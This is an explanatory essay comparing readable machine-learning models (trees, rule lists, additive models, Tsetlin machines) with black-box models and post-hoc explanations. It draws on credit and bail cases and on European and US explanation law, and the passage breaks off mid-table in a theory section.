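# White-box symbolic learners as alternatives to black-box models, and what they cost in performance

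## What white-box symbolic learners are and why they are proposed

White-box symbolic learners are machine-learning methods that produce models people can read. They learn explicit rules, logical clauses or formulas from past examples and apply them to predict new cases. A bank's model might contain the rule "if the applicant missed two payments last year and has used up most of the available credit, decline". White-box learners include decision trees, rule lists, generalized additive models, which add up one learned curve per input, and Tsetlin machines, which combine the votes of many small learned rules. They are alternatives to black-box models such as neural networks and large collections of trees, which compute predictions from thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can follow by eye. Advocates propose white-box learners for decisions that somebody may have to check, correct or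 dispute, such as loans, bail and diagnoses. Critics say that readable models predict less accurately or take more effort to build.

The Apple Card led to a well-documented lending dispute. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the card in August 2019, with the bank making the credit decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns, and that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. He blamed a "black box" algorithm. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's. Within days, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

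The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination, deliberate or otherwise. The department ran a regression analysis on nearly 400,000 New York applications and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit files, for instance because only one of them was on the mortgage. For every person who had complained to the department, the bank could name the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. The department did fault the bank's transparency, because customers had little insight into their terms and, under the original policy, had to wait six months to appeal them.

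So the bank could give reasons, and did when the regulator asked. The couple would have learned nothing from even a perfectly readable model if Goldman Sachs had kept it private.

### Too complex, or merely secret

A white-box model has a structure that shows how it reaches each prediction, and its makers intend people to read it. A feature is one named input to a model, such as age or the presence of a word. In tabular data, each row is a case and each column is a feature with its own meaning. Credit files are usually tabular, but photographs are not, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

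In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes two meanings of "black box": a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, or a proprietary one. The essay appeared in a journal in 2019 and remains the standard statement of the case for white-box models, which Rudin calls "interpretable". Her example of the proprietary kind is COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if its owner released it. Publishing every weight of a neural network, by contrast, would do almost nothing to make it understandable.

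A model's complexity also depends on its size. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but gave random forests, his own preferred method, an F, although a forest is just a collection of trees that vote. A single tree is easy to follow, but Breiman called following a vote among a hundred "Herculean". Advocates of white-box models therefore care about sparsity, which means having few leaves, rules, clauses or non-zero coefficients. Rudin cites an old finding in psychology that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Whether readers actually understand small models is a separate question with its own literature.

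### Reasons for wanting a readable model

White-box symbolic learners are proposed mainly because the calculation that produces a prediction also explains it. Someone who traces a case down a decision tree sees the exact conditions that determined the prediction, without needing a separate explanation method that could identify the wrong ones.

This guarantee covers only the model, as a story of Breiman's shows. In the late 1970s he studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts, grew a large decision tree and explained it to the state's assembled judges. One split was on "District N", where cases took longer. On his way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge could see exactly how the tree worked but still read too much into it, because the split showed only that the district helped to predict delay, not why cases there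 took longer. In other experiments, Breiman also found that dropping a random 2 or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error, so an equally good tree might have had no split on District N.

Readable models also make it easier to spot errors in the data. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin points out that if 1% of them are mistyped, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%, compared with about 5% for a model with five inputs. This is an argument for short models rather than readable ones, since a published form with 130 questions would have just as many typing errors. If a short model is also readable, the person whose data was entered can check every entry that affected the result.

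A borrower who learns that a missed payment lowered her limit can contest the result by showing that she paid, or by arguing that one late bill should not weigh so much. Judges and doctors also need to know which factors a model uses, so that they can account for facts it leaves out. The COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to combine the score and the charge themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. With a readable model, a judge could see that the charge was missing and correct for it without fear of counting it twice.

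Finally, domain experts can repair a model they understand. From 2007, Rudin's team worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. But the power company's engineers could read the regression. Their comments helped the team find faults in the dataset and reframe the problem, and accuracy rose. If that is typical, readability improves accuracy in a way that the usual comparison of algorithms on one fixed dataset doesn't measure. However, this is one team's account of its own project, and nobody ran a parallel project in which engineers worked from a black box with explanations attached.

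### Explaining the black box instead

Much of the field has instead kept black-box models and used separate methods to explain their predictions after training. These explanations are called post-hoc explanations. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. LIME, which works on any kind of model, marks the features that mattered most to a single prediction. SHAP takes the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. For example, an applicant might learn that her debts lowered her score by twelve points and her income raised it by five. Researchers can also train a white-box model to imitate the black box's predictions, then inspect this surrogate model.

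Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should not rest on explanations of black-box models. A surrogate that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. Any other surrogate is wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten.

A surrogate model can also reproduce a black box's outputs without using the same variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce the scores of a model that does not use it, and COMPAS may be such a model. Other explanations contain too little detail to be proved wrong. Rudin prints two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog,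 showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Anyone debugging a black box that comes with an explanation model also has to check two models instead of one.

Rudin's dilemma works against surrogates that stand in for the whole model, but it has less force against narrower statements. "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" can be exactly true of even a very complex model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered application. Rudin instead criticizes these counterfactual explanations because the smallest change that would flip the result varies from person to person, and knowing it does not help anyone weigh facts from outside the database.

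The philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) make the best reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They grant that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. Human experts' accounts of their own judgements seldom match the process that produced them either, and people still rely on those accounts. They judge explanations by whether they help. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw saliency maps with the AI system's output than when they saw the output alone. The maps made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds an analogy with science, where deliberately simplified models give real understanding,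 and notes that a white-box model is also a simplification of the world.

The radiology result is good evidence that explanations can be worth having. But the experiment had no white-box arm, so it doesn't show whether an explained black box is better than a white-box model. Hatherley and colleagues also report studies with the opposite result, including one in which people and machines together did worse with explanations than without. The analogy with science doesn't quite hold either. A white-box model may describe the world poorly, but it shows exactly how it reached a decision, which is what someone contesting that decision needs to know.

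Rudin's argument is strongest where the person reading an explanation has reason to distrust the party that supplies it. A radiologist and the supplier of a saliency map both want the lesion found, but the interests of a lender and a rejected applicant are less well aligned. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that local explanations leave a provider so much choice that it can pick the one that suits it without being detected. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the related criticism that such explanations are unstable, since two almost identical applicants can receive the same prediction and very different explanations.

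### The claim that accuracy requires complexity

The case for white-box models is disputed because they can be less accurate. Breiman argued that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. On ten datasets, he compared random forests with single trees grown by CART, his own method from 1984. The forest cut the error from 17.1% to 6.2% on scanned handwritten digits and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer records, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes records. It would also have ranked first on all four datasets he used from an earlier comparison of 18 classifiers. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, which is roughly the approach later called post-hoc explanation.

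Fifteen years later, in 2016, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) illustrated the claim with a chart when it announced a research programme on explainable AI. The chart showed more accurate learning methods as less explainable. Rudin calls it fictional. It was not drawn from data, and its axes have no units. She also doubts that a fair experiment could produce such a chart, since that might require comparing CART from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. She is right about the chart, but its flaws don't disprove the claim, which Breiman supported with real error rates.

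Rudin's more substantial answer, to Breiman himself, is that by simple models he meant linear models and CART trees, and that CART picks one split at a time and prunes later, without ever searching for the best small tree. Modern algorithms can find accurate sparse trees that CART misses. She limits her claim to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as with reoffending or loan default. On these she expects many different models to do about equally well, some of them simple (the idea behind Rashomon sets). Handwritten digits have very little noise, because the image almost always determines the digit. Breiman's figures fit this fairly well, with a large gain on digits and a tiny one on diabetes, although ten datasets are too few to settle the question.

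The objection to white-box models also combines two separate concerns, accuracy and resources. The accuracy gap is the score of the best black-box model minus that of the best white-box model on the same data. The resources are computing time, energy and the hours of subject experts. Rudin denies that the accuracy gap is usually significant on tabular data with meaningful features, but she accepts the concern about resources. Finding the best sparse model is computationally hard in the worst case, somebody has to decide what counts as readable in each field, and many organisations have no analysts with the training. She replies that for high-stakes decisions a flawed model is more expensive than this extra work, but she gives no figures. Using more resources also need not mean a larger accuracy gap, since a long search may produce a list of five rules that predicts as well as any other model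 and that a clerk can apply by hand.

Vendors also stand to lose revenue, since few customers will pay per prediction for a rule short enough to fit on an index card. Rudin thought only policy could overcome this obstacle.

### What the law asks for

European law now gives people a fairly strong right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them contest significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* repeated the complaint in June 2026, relying on a 2017 article.

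A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. Information the firm later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court also held that a firm cannot refuse to explain a procedure because it is complex, and that a firm claiming trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A surrogate that relies on different features from the real model seems unlikely to meet the "actually applied" requirement.

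The Court did not require a white-box model, though, and parts of the judgment make it easier to comply with a black-box model. Handing over a complex formula, or a description of every step, is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An additive model with dozens of curves could fail that test even if the firm disclosed all of it. But a national court may accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation from any model by changing the inputs and running it again.

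Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to explanation for people significantly and adversely affected by a decision involving a high-risk AI system. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The compliance firm Secure Privacy lists credit scoring and hiring tools among the systems covered. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right also applies when a human makes the final decision, unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions.

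It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, along with the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in another chapter and is not on the list of postponed provisions, so on its face it already applies. A company could still argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect. The amended Act also exempts many systems already on the market by then, unless their designs change significantly. Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision but does not require a particular kind of model.

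American credit law requires less. As the New York State Department of Financial Services described it in 2021, a lender must give reasons when it denies credit but need not explain the amount or terms when it grants credit. The entrepreneur's wife had received an offer, so she had no right to know why it was so small. The law forbids lenders to consider sex or marital status, but the duty to give reasons does not require them to use a model that customers can read.

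None of these rules requires a white-box model. Rudin proposed a rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a white-box model with the same level of performance exists. She also proposed a milder rule that would require any organisation introducing a black box to report how accurately white-box methods perform on the same task.

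## How the learners build rules from features

Most white-box symbolic learners work with conditions that are either true or false, such as "missed a payment last year." A number like income is turned into several conditions, one for each threshold that might matter, such as "at least €20,000" and "at least €25,000." The learners differ in how they combine these conditions. A tree nests them, a rule list puts them in order, an additive model adds up points for each, and a Tsetlin machine joins them into small clauses that vote. The choice matters because a pattern that takes one line in one form can take dozens in another.

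### Trees grown one split at a time

A decision tree sends each case through a series of conditions to a leaf, which holds the prediction. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-learn, shows a small tree that sorts iris flowers into three species by petal width. The tree assigns flowers with petals up to 0.80 cm wide to the first species, those with wider petals up to 1.75 cm to the second, and the rest to the third. A flower with petals 1.6 cm wide goes to the second species because 1.6 lies between 0.80 and 1.75, which fully explains the prediction. The dataset also records petal length and sepal size, but this tree doesn't use them.

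CART grows a tree from the top. It starts with all the training cases in one group, tries every feature and every threshold, and measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. The usual measure is Gini impurity:

H = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class k, so H is zero when every member of the group has the same outcome. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their size. CART chooses the split with the lowest score, then repeats this inside each group. The iris data contain 50 flowers from each of three species, so the impurity at the top is 3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.67. Cutting at 0.80 cm puts one species alone on the left, with impurity 0, and the other two in equal numbers on the right, with impurity 0.5. The weighted average is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.33, half the impurity at the top.

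A tree that keeps splitting ends up memorising its training cases, so CART prunes it afterwards. It keeps the part of the tree that minimises error plus α times the number of leaves, where the user sets α. For each branch, the algorithm calculates how much the error would rise per leaf removed if a single leaf replaced the branch. Suppose a branch with five leaves misclassifies 2% of all cases and a single leaf would misclassify 3%. Replacing the branch removes four leaves and adds one percentage point of error, or 0.25 points per leaf. If α is 0.005, or 0.5 points per leaf, CART prunes the branch because the rise in error per leaf is smaller than α.

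The weakness of CART is that it picks each split for its immediate benefit. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions, A and B, holds (XOR), and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either A or B leaves half yes and half no on both sides, which is no improvement. CART will therefore prefer an irrelevant feature that happens to correlate slightly with the outcome, although a tree that split on A and then split both branches on B would make no mistakes with only four leaves. Pruning can't fix this, because it only removes branches from the tree CART has already grown.

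### Searching for the best small tree

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that someone who uses a greedy method has no way of knowing how far the tree falls short of the best one. Their algorithm, GOSDT (pronounced "ghost"), minimises

error + λ × number of leaves

over every tree that the features allow. This has the same form as CART's pruning rule. The difference is that GOSDT does not first commit itself to one large tree.

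With λ = 0.005, a tree with 4 leaves that misclassifies 18% of the training cases scores 0.18 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.20. A tree with 12 leaves that misclassifies 17.5% scores 0.175 + 12 × 0.005 = 0.235. Lower scores are better, so the smaller tree is preferred. At this λ, each extra leaf has to remove half a percentage point of error to justify itself, but here the eight extra leaves together removed only half a point. The larger tree would score better only if λ were below 0.000625.

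Checking every possible tree is infeasible for datasets of realistic size, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every dataset. In many practical cases, GOSDT avoids an exhaustive search by proving that most trees don't need to be checked. For any group of cases that could share a branch, it keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable score. For example, if 100 of 1,000 training cases reach a branch and 30 of them are defaulters, a single leaf predicting repayment makes 30 errors, so the best score for the branch is at most 0.030 + 0.005 = 0.035. Some of the 100 may have identical features but different outcomes, and any tree must give those cases the same prediction. If that makes 12 errors unavoidable, the best score is at least 0.012 + 0.005 = 0.017.

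For each possible split of the group, GOSDT adds the lower bounds of the two resulting subgroups. If the sum is higher than a score it has already found, no tree containing that split can be the best, so the algorithm discards all of them at once. As the search goes deeper, GOSDT tightens the remaining bounds and passes them back up. When the upper and lower bounds for the whole dataset meet, the algorithm has found the best tree and proved that no other tree is better. If the user stops the search early, the gap between the bounds shows how much better another tree could be at most.

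GOSDT also saves work by identifying each group by the cases in it, not the path that led to it. "Missed a payment, then high debt" and "high debt, then missed a payment" select the same people, so the algorithm solves that group only once.

Continuous features make the search much larger, since every gap between two recorded values, such as incomes, is a possible threshold. Some earlier programs reduced the number by ruling out any threshold between two neighbouring cases with the same outcome. This can exclude the best tree, which may need a threshold that looks useless on its own. Lin and colleagues constructed a two-feature dataset on which this exclusion lowers the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. GOSDT keeps all thresholds, so it can handle only a few continuous features.

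GOSDT's trees can be much smaller than CART's. For Monk 2, a classic test dataset, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a CART tree with 16 leaves next to a GOSDT tree with 9. But a GOSDT tree is optimal only for the training cases, the chosen λ and the chosen measure of error. Lin and colleagues got different optimal trees from the same data when they changed the measure, for example to one that penalises missed positives more heavily than false alarms.

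Trees are compact when a few conditions matter and the answer to one determines which to check next, but they grow large when a rule depends on a count. Suppose a patient needs treatment if at least three of six warning signs are present. A path through the tree can end in "yes" only after three signs are found present, and there are 20 ways to choose three signs out of six. A path can end in "no" only after four signs are found absent, which gives 15 more. Any tree that states this rule exactly therefore needs at least 35 leaves. The number of leaves grows even faster for patterns like XOR. A tree that checks whether an odd number of ten conditions hold needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, since a single unchecked condition could reverse the answer.

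### Rule lists

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches decides the case. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives an example learned from ProPublica's COMPAS data. The list predicts a new offence within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no new offence for everyone else.

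A 22-year-old with five priors fails the age condition of the first rule and has too many priors for the second, but matches the third. To overturn the result, he would have to show that he has fewer than two priors, since two or three would match the second rule and more than three would match the third. A reader therefore has to keep the earlier rules in mind as well as the one that applied. The order of these three rules does not matter because they all predict the same thing, but order does matter when an earlier rule makes an exception to a later one.

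The CORELS algorithm looks for the list of rules that minimises the share of training cases misclassified plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an added rule must correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth including. The candidates are short combinations of conditions that the program collects beforehand. Since 100 candidates can form about nine billion different lists of five rules, CORELS has to discard most lists without evaluating them.

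CORELS can rule out many lists fairly easily because the first matching rule decides each case, so later rules can't undo an earlier rule's mistakes. Suppose the first three rules already misclassify 17% of the cases. With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, any list that begins with them must score at least 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20. If the search has already found a complete list that scores 0.19, it can discard every list that begins with those three rules. When lists differ only in the order of their rules, CORELS keeps the most accurate one. The penalty also limits the length of the best list. Predicting the more common outcome for everyone is wrong at most half the time, so at λ = 0.01 a list of more than 50 rules could never be the best. Like GOSDT, CORELS ends with a certificate that no better list exists among the candidates.

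Every rule list is a tree with one long branch, and every tree can become a rule list with one rule per leaf. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites a 1987 proof by Ronald Rivest that rule lists are strictly more expressive than trees of the same size. Size in that proof means the depth of the tree or the number of conditions in the longest rule, so the proof doesn't guarantee a short list. Lists work well for "any of these situations" and for general rules with exceptions. They handle "at least three of the six warning signs" somewhat better than trees do, but still need 15 rules that each predict "no" when four particular signs are absent, followed by "yes" for everyone else.

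### Additive models

An additive model can do this sum directly. It gives one point for each sign and compares the total with three. In general, a GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that converts one feature into points, and each fᵢⱼ is a table for a pair of features. Many GAMs have no pair tables. The link function g translates between points and predictions. When the model predicts an amount, such as a price, the points can simply be euros. For yes-or-no outcomes they are usually log-odds, which take some getting used to. A contribution of +0.7 raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but it raises a probability of 4.7% only to 9.1%.

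Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Rudin uses age to show why this is too simple. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't represent.

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, learns a curve for each feature from many small trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. All curves start flat. The algorithm fits a small tree to the model's current errors using only the first feature. It adds a small fraction of the tree's correction to that feature's curve, then moves to the next feature and fits a tree to the remaining errors. After the last feature it starts again from the first, often for thousands of rounds. Training normally stops when predictions on held-out cases stop improving. Each tree uses only one feature, so all the trees for that feature add up to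 one curve, and the trees are no longer needed.

InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* currently allows two leaves per tree and adds 4% of each correction by default. A tree with two leaves has a single threshold, and the model adds one number below it and another above it. An EBM curve is therefore a step function, even if it looks smooth on a plot.

InterpretML's *EBM Internals* illustrates the arithmetic and the stepped curve with a toy model trained on three cases, each with a country and a number. The model starts from a baseline of 450. Fiji adds 84.55 and Peru subtracts 42.28. A number below 7.5 adds 42.28, one from 7.5 up to 8.5 adds 15.45, and one of 8.5 or more subtracts 57.72. For Fiji and 8.0, the prediction is 450 + 84.55 + 15.45 = 550. Three rules produce the same curve for the number: start with 42.28, subtract 26.83 if the number is at least 7.5, and subtract another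 73.17 if it is at least 8.5.

Real curves have far more steps. By default an EBM divides a feature into as many as 1,024 bands, so people read its curves as graphs. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) presents an additive model that stays close to a written list. For yes-or-no outcomes, the model keeps at most one low and one high threshold per numerical feature. On records of liver patients, the signs of advanced disease it picked out included bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL and albumin of at most 2.97 g/dL. Doctors already use thresholds to talk about laboratory results, although these cut-offs are more extreme than the limits of the normal ranges.

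The toy model also shows that two models can fit the same data equally well but explain it differently, though its documentation does not mention this. The three cases are Peru with 7.0 and an outcome of 450, Fiji with 8.0 and 550, and Peru with 9.0 and 350. Another model could fit them just as well by ignoring the country and having the three bands of the number contribute 0, +100 and −100. The toy model attributes most of the increase in the Fiji case to the country, while the other model attributes none of it to the country. Each explanation is exactly true of its own model. The example is extreme because it has only three cases, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever two features carry overlapping information, as income and rent do.

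The small steps and the fixed rotation among features are meant to deal with this by spreading credit among the features. Since February 2024, however, InterpretML has by default taken ten greedy steps for each step in the rotation. According to the documentation, this can improve accuracy but may change the graphs. A software update could therefore change how much a person's income appears to have mattered.

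Caruana (2020), one of the designers of explainable boosting machines (EBMs), describes in his lecture slides how the algorithm first fits the single-feature curves and freezes them. It then calculates the remaining errors, ranks all pairs of features by how well they match those errors, and uses boosting to fit a table for each of the best pairs. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, and the current default keeps 27. Each table is a grid that readers can view as a heat map.

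Additive models are compact for counts, scores and gradual trends, but they fail where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of A and B holds, so it needs low totals for "neither" and "both" and high totals for "only A" and "only B". Without a table for the pair, an additive model can't produce these totals, because the two low totals and the two high totals are made of the same four contributions and must add up to the same sum. A table for the pair A and B solves the problem. For the same reason, pair tables can't represent whether an odd number of three conditions hold, so the user has to add a table for all three by hand.

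Symbolic regression searches among mathematical expressions built from features, constants and operations such as addition, division and logarithms, without fixing the model's form in advance. The programs typically keep a pool of formulas, alter and recombine them at random, and retain those that fit well for their length. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) included only one such program, PySR, in a large comparison of white-box models because the search takes so much computing. To trace a prediction, the reader puts the case's numbers into the formula. Symbolic regression works best with ratios and products. "Debt divided by income" is one short expression, while a tree can only approximate it with a series of thresholds on both features. The method works poorly on patchy data, such as insurance premiums that differ between postcodes without any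 pattern, because each exception needs its own term. Even a short formula can be hard to understand, for example if it has a logarithm inside an exponent.

### Tsetlin machines

*The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) introduced a learner that builds clauses and classifies by counting their votes. Each clause is made of literals, which are true-or-false features and their negations. Numeric features must first be turned into true-or-false ones by comparing them with thresholds. For example, *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026), a recent software package, shows the literal "worst_perimeter>=105.9" from a medical dataset. A clause is true when all its literals are true, and it votes only when it is true. Half of the clauses vote for the outcome and the other half vote against it. The machine answers "yes" if at least as many clauses vote for the outcome as against it.

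Suppose a small machine decides on loans based on three features: whether the applicant has a steady job, has missed a payment in the last year, and has a high card balance. It has learned four clauses, shown here for an applicant with all three features.

| Clause | Literals | Votes to | For this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | steady job AND NOT missed payment | approve | false |
| 2 | missed payment AND high balance | decline | true |
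| 3 | NOT high balance | approve | false |
| 4 | NOT steady job AND high balance | decline | false |

The total is 0 − 1 = −1, so the machine declines the loan. The only vote came from clause 2, which was true because of the missed payment and the high balance. The clauses that cast no vote also matter, because a different input could have made them true. If the applicant had paid on time, clause 2 would have been false and clause 1 true, moving the total from −1 to +1. If the balance had been low instead, clause 3 would have voted to approve in place of clause 2, with the same result. Losing the job would have added a second vote against approval.

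With three features there are only eight kinds of applicant, and checking each one shows that the machine approves everyone with a low balance, plus those with a high balance who have a steady job and no missed payment. A tree with four leaves or a rule list with two rules and a default could express the same policy, so the four clauses describe the model correctly but not as briefly as possible.

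Learning means deciding which literals go into which clause. Each clause has a separate automaton for every literal, so the loan machine has 4 × 6 = 24 automata. This type of automaton, which M. L. Tsetlin devised in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, is a counter that runs from 1 to 2N. It leaves its literal out of the clause when the count is in the lower half and includes it when the count is in the upper half. A reward moves the counter further into its current half. A penalty moves it towards the middle, and enough penalties move it into the other half.

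The machine goes through the training cases one at a time and gives its clauses two kinds of feedback. Type I makes a clause match cases like the current one, and Type II stops a clause from matching the current case. When the correct answer is "yes", clauses that vote "yes" receive Type I and clauses that vote "no" receive Type II. When the correct answer is "no", the two groups swap feedback types.

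| State of the clause and literal | Type I moves the counter | Type II moves the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Clause true, literal true | towards include, with probability (s − 1)/s | not at all |
| Clause true, literal false | towards exclude, with probability 1/s | towards include, always |
| Clause false | towards exclude, with probability 1/s | not at all |

The user sets the specificity, s, and a larger s gives longer clauses that match rarer patterns. Suppose a literal is true whenever its clause is, and the clause is true for a share p of the cases that give it Type I feedback. The feedback then pushes the literal into the clause at a rate of p(s − 1)/s and out at a rate of (1 − p)/s. These rates are equal when p = 1/s. With s = 4, a clause therefore tends to gain literals while it matches more than a quarter of those cases and to lose them when it matches fewer.

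Each clause gets feedback on only some cases. The user also sets a vote target, T, and the machine limits the vote total to the range −T to T. If the limited total is v, each clause receives feedback with probability (T − v)/2T when the correct answer is "yes", or (T + v)/2T when it is "no". Feedback therefore stops once the vote reaches T for a "yes" case or −T for a "no" case. Dumbre, Jiao and Granmo (2025) explain in *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* that this spreads the clauses over different patterns. Without it, they could all learn the most common one.

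Suppose the declined applicant was a training case, the correct answer was "approve", T is 2 and s is 4. The vote was −1, so each clause gets feedback with probability (2 + 1)/4, or 75%. Clause 2 wrongly voted to decline. If it is selected, Type II feedback moves the counters of all three literals that are false for this applicant one step towards inclusion. If the counter for "NOT steady job" crosses the middle first, the clause becomes "missed payment AND high balance AND NOT steady job" and no longer matches her. Clauses 1 and 3 should have voted but did not. If selected, they get Type I feedback, which gives each of their counters a 25% chance of moving one step towards exclusion. If clause 1 eventually drops "NOT missed payment", it will vote to approve anyone with a steady job. Clause 4 correctly did not vote, so it does not change.

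This procedure can learn XOR, which is hard for greedy trees to learn. A clause that contains only A correctly matches the cases where A holds alone, but it also wrongly matches those where A and B both hold. "NOT B" is false in those wrongly matched cases, so Type II feedback pushes it into the clause. Thambawita and colleagues trained a machine on 12 features, only two of which mattered, with 40% of the training labels wrong. The machine produced the rules "IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1" and "IF x1 AND NOT x0 THEN 1", which exactly match the pattern behind the data.

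Granmo argues that the machine finds the most accurate logical formula with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This assurance is weak because a finished training run doesn't come with a certificate like those from GOSDT and CORELS. Thambawita and colleagues compared six software packages on the same XOR task with 40% wrong labels, and five got every test case right. The sixth, which uses different starting states and a shared pool of clauses, got only 55% right, little better than guessing.

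Tsetlin machines can compactly represent patterns of the form "any of these combinations", and because their clauses vote, they can also represent rules that depend on how many conditions hold. For the rule "at least three of the six warning signs", twelve clauses with one literal each are enough: six that vote "yes" when a sign is present and six that vote "no" when one is absent. With three signs present the votes are tied, and a tie means "yes". Odd-or-even patterns still need many clauses, at least 512 for ten conditions if every vote counts the same. A gradual trend, such as a price that rises with floor area, needs a clause for every step. Because a literal is either true or false, the machine has no measure of similarity. Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, note that on text it performs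 poorly with related words that were not in its training data, so a clause about a "superb" film would not help with a "magnificent" one.

Practical machines are also much larger than the loan example. The benchmarks that Thambawita and colleagues ran use 2,000 clauses for each handwritten digit and 10,000 per class for film reviews. Giving clauses different weights reduces the number, since one heavy clause can replace several copies. People can still trace a prediction exactly, but the trace may list hundreds of clauses, so they turn to summaries. Dumbre and colleagues, for instance, rank each feature by multiplying the number of clauses that contain it by the total weight of those clauses. Such a ranking does not show how the features combine or whether each one counts for or against an outcome, so it would leave a borrower in much the same position as a post-hoc explanation of a black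 box would.

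## When theory says simple models must lose accuracy

Limiting a decision tree to ten leaves makes it easier to read and does not necessarily make it less accurate. The limit cannot improve the best available tree, because the full set of trees already includes those with ten leaves. But a learner has to choose a tree using a limited sample of cases, and having more trees to choose from gives it more ways to choose a bad one.

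Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out when requiring models to be interpretable reduces accuracy. They leave interpretability undefined and assume that somebody judges each model in a large class to be readable or not. The readable models form a smaller class, which might contain the trees below a certain depth, or the neural networks whose saliency maps a panel of people finds sensible. The judgement may depend on the task and the audience but not on the training data.

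### Approximation error and estimation error

Let R(h) be the probability that model h misclassifies a new case, and let ĥ be the model that the algorithm learned. Its error has two parts:

R(ĥ) = min R(h) + [R(ĥ) − min R(h)]

The first part, the approximation error, is the minimum error over all models in the class. It includes mistakes that no model could avoid, and more data can't reduce it. The second part, the estimation error, is the extra error that arises because the algorithm was trained on only a sample and so missed the best model. Moving to a readable class can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged, but it often lowers the estimation error.

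Here is an example with invented figures, in which each cell adds the approximation error to the estimation error.

| | White-box class | Black-box class |
|---|---|---|
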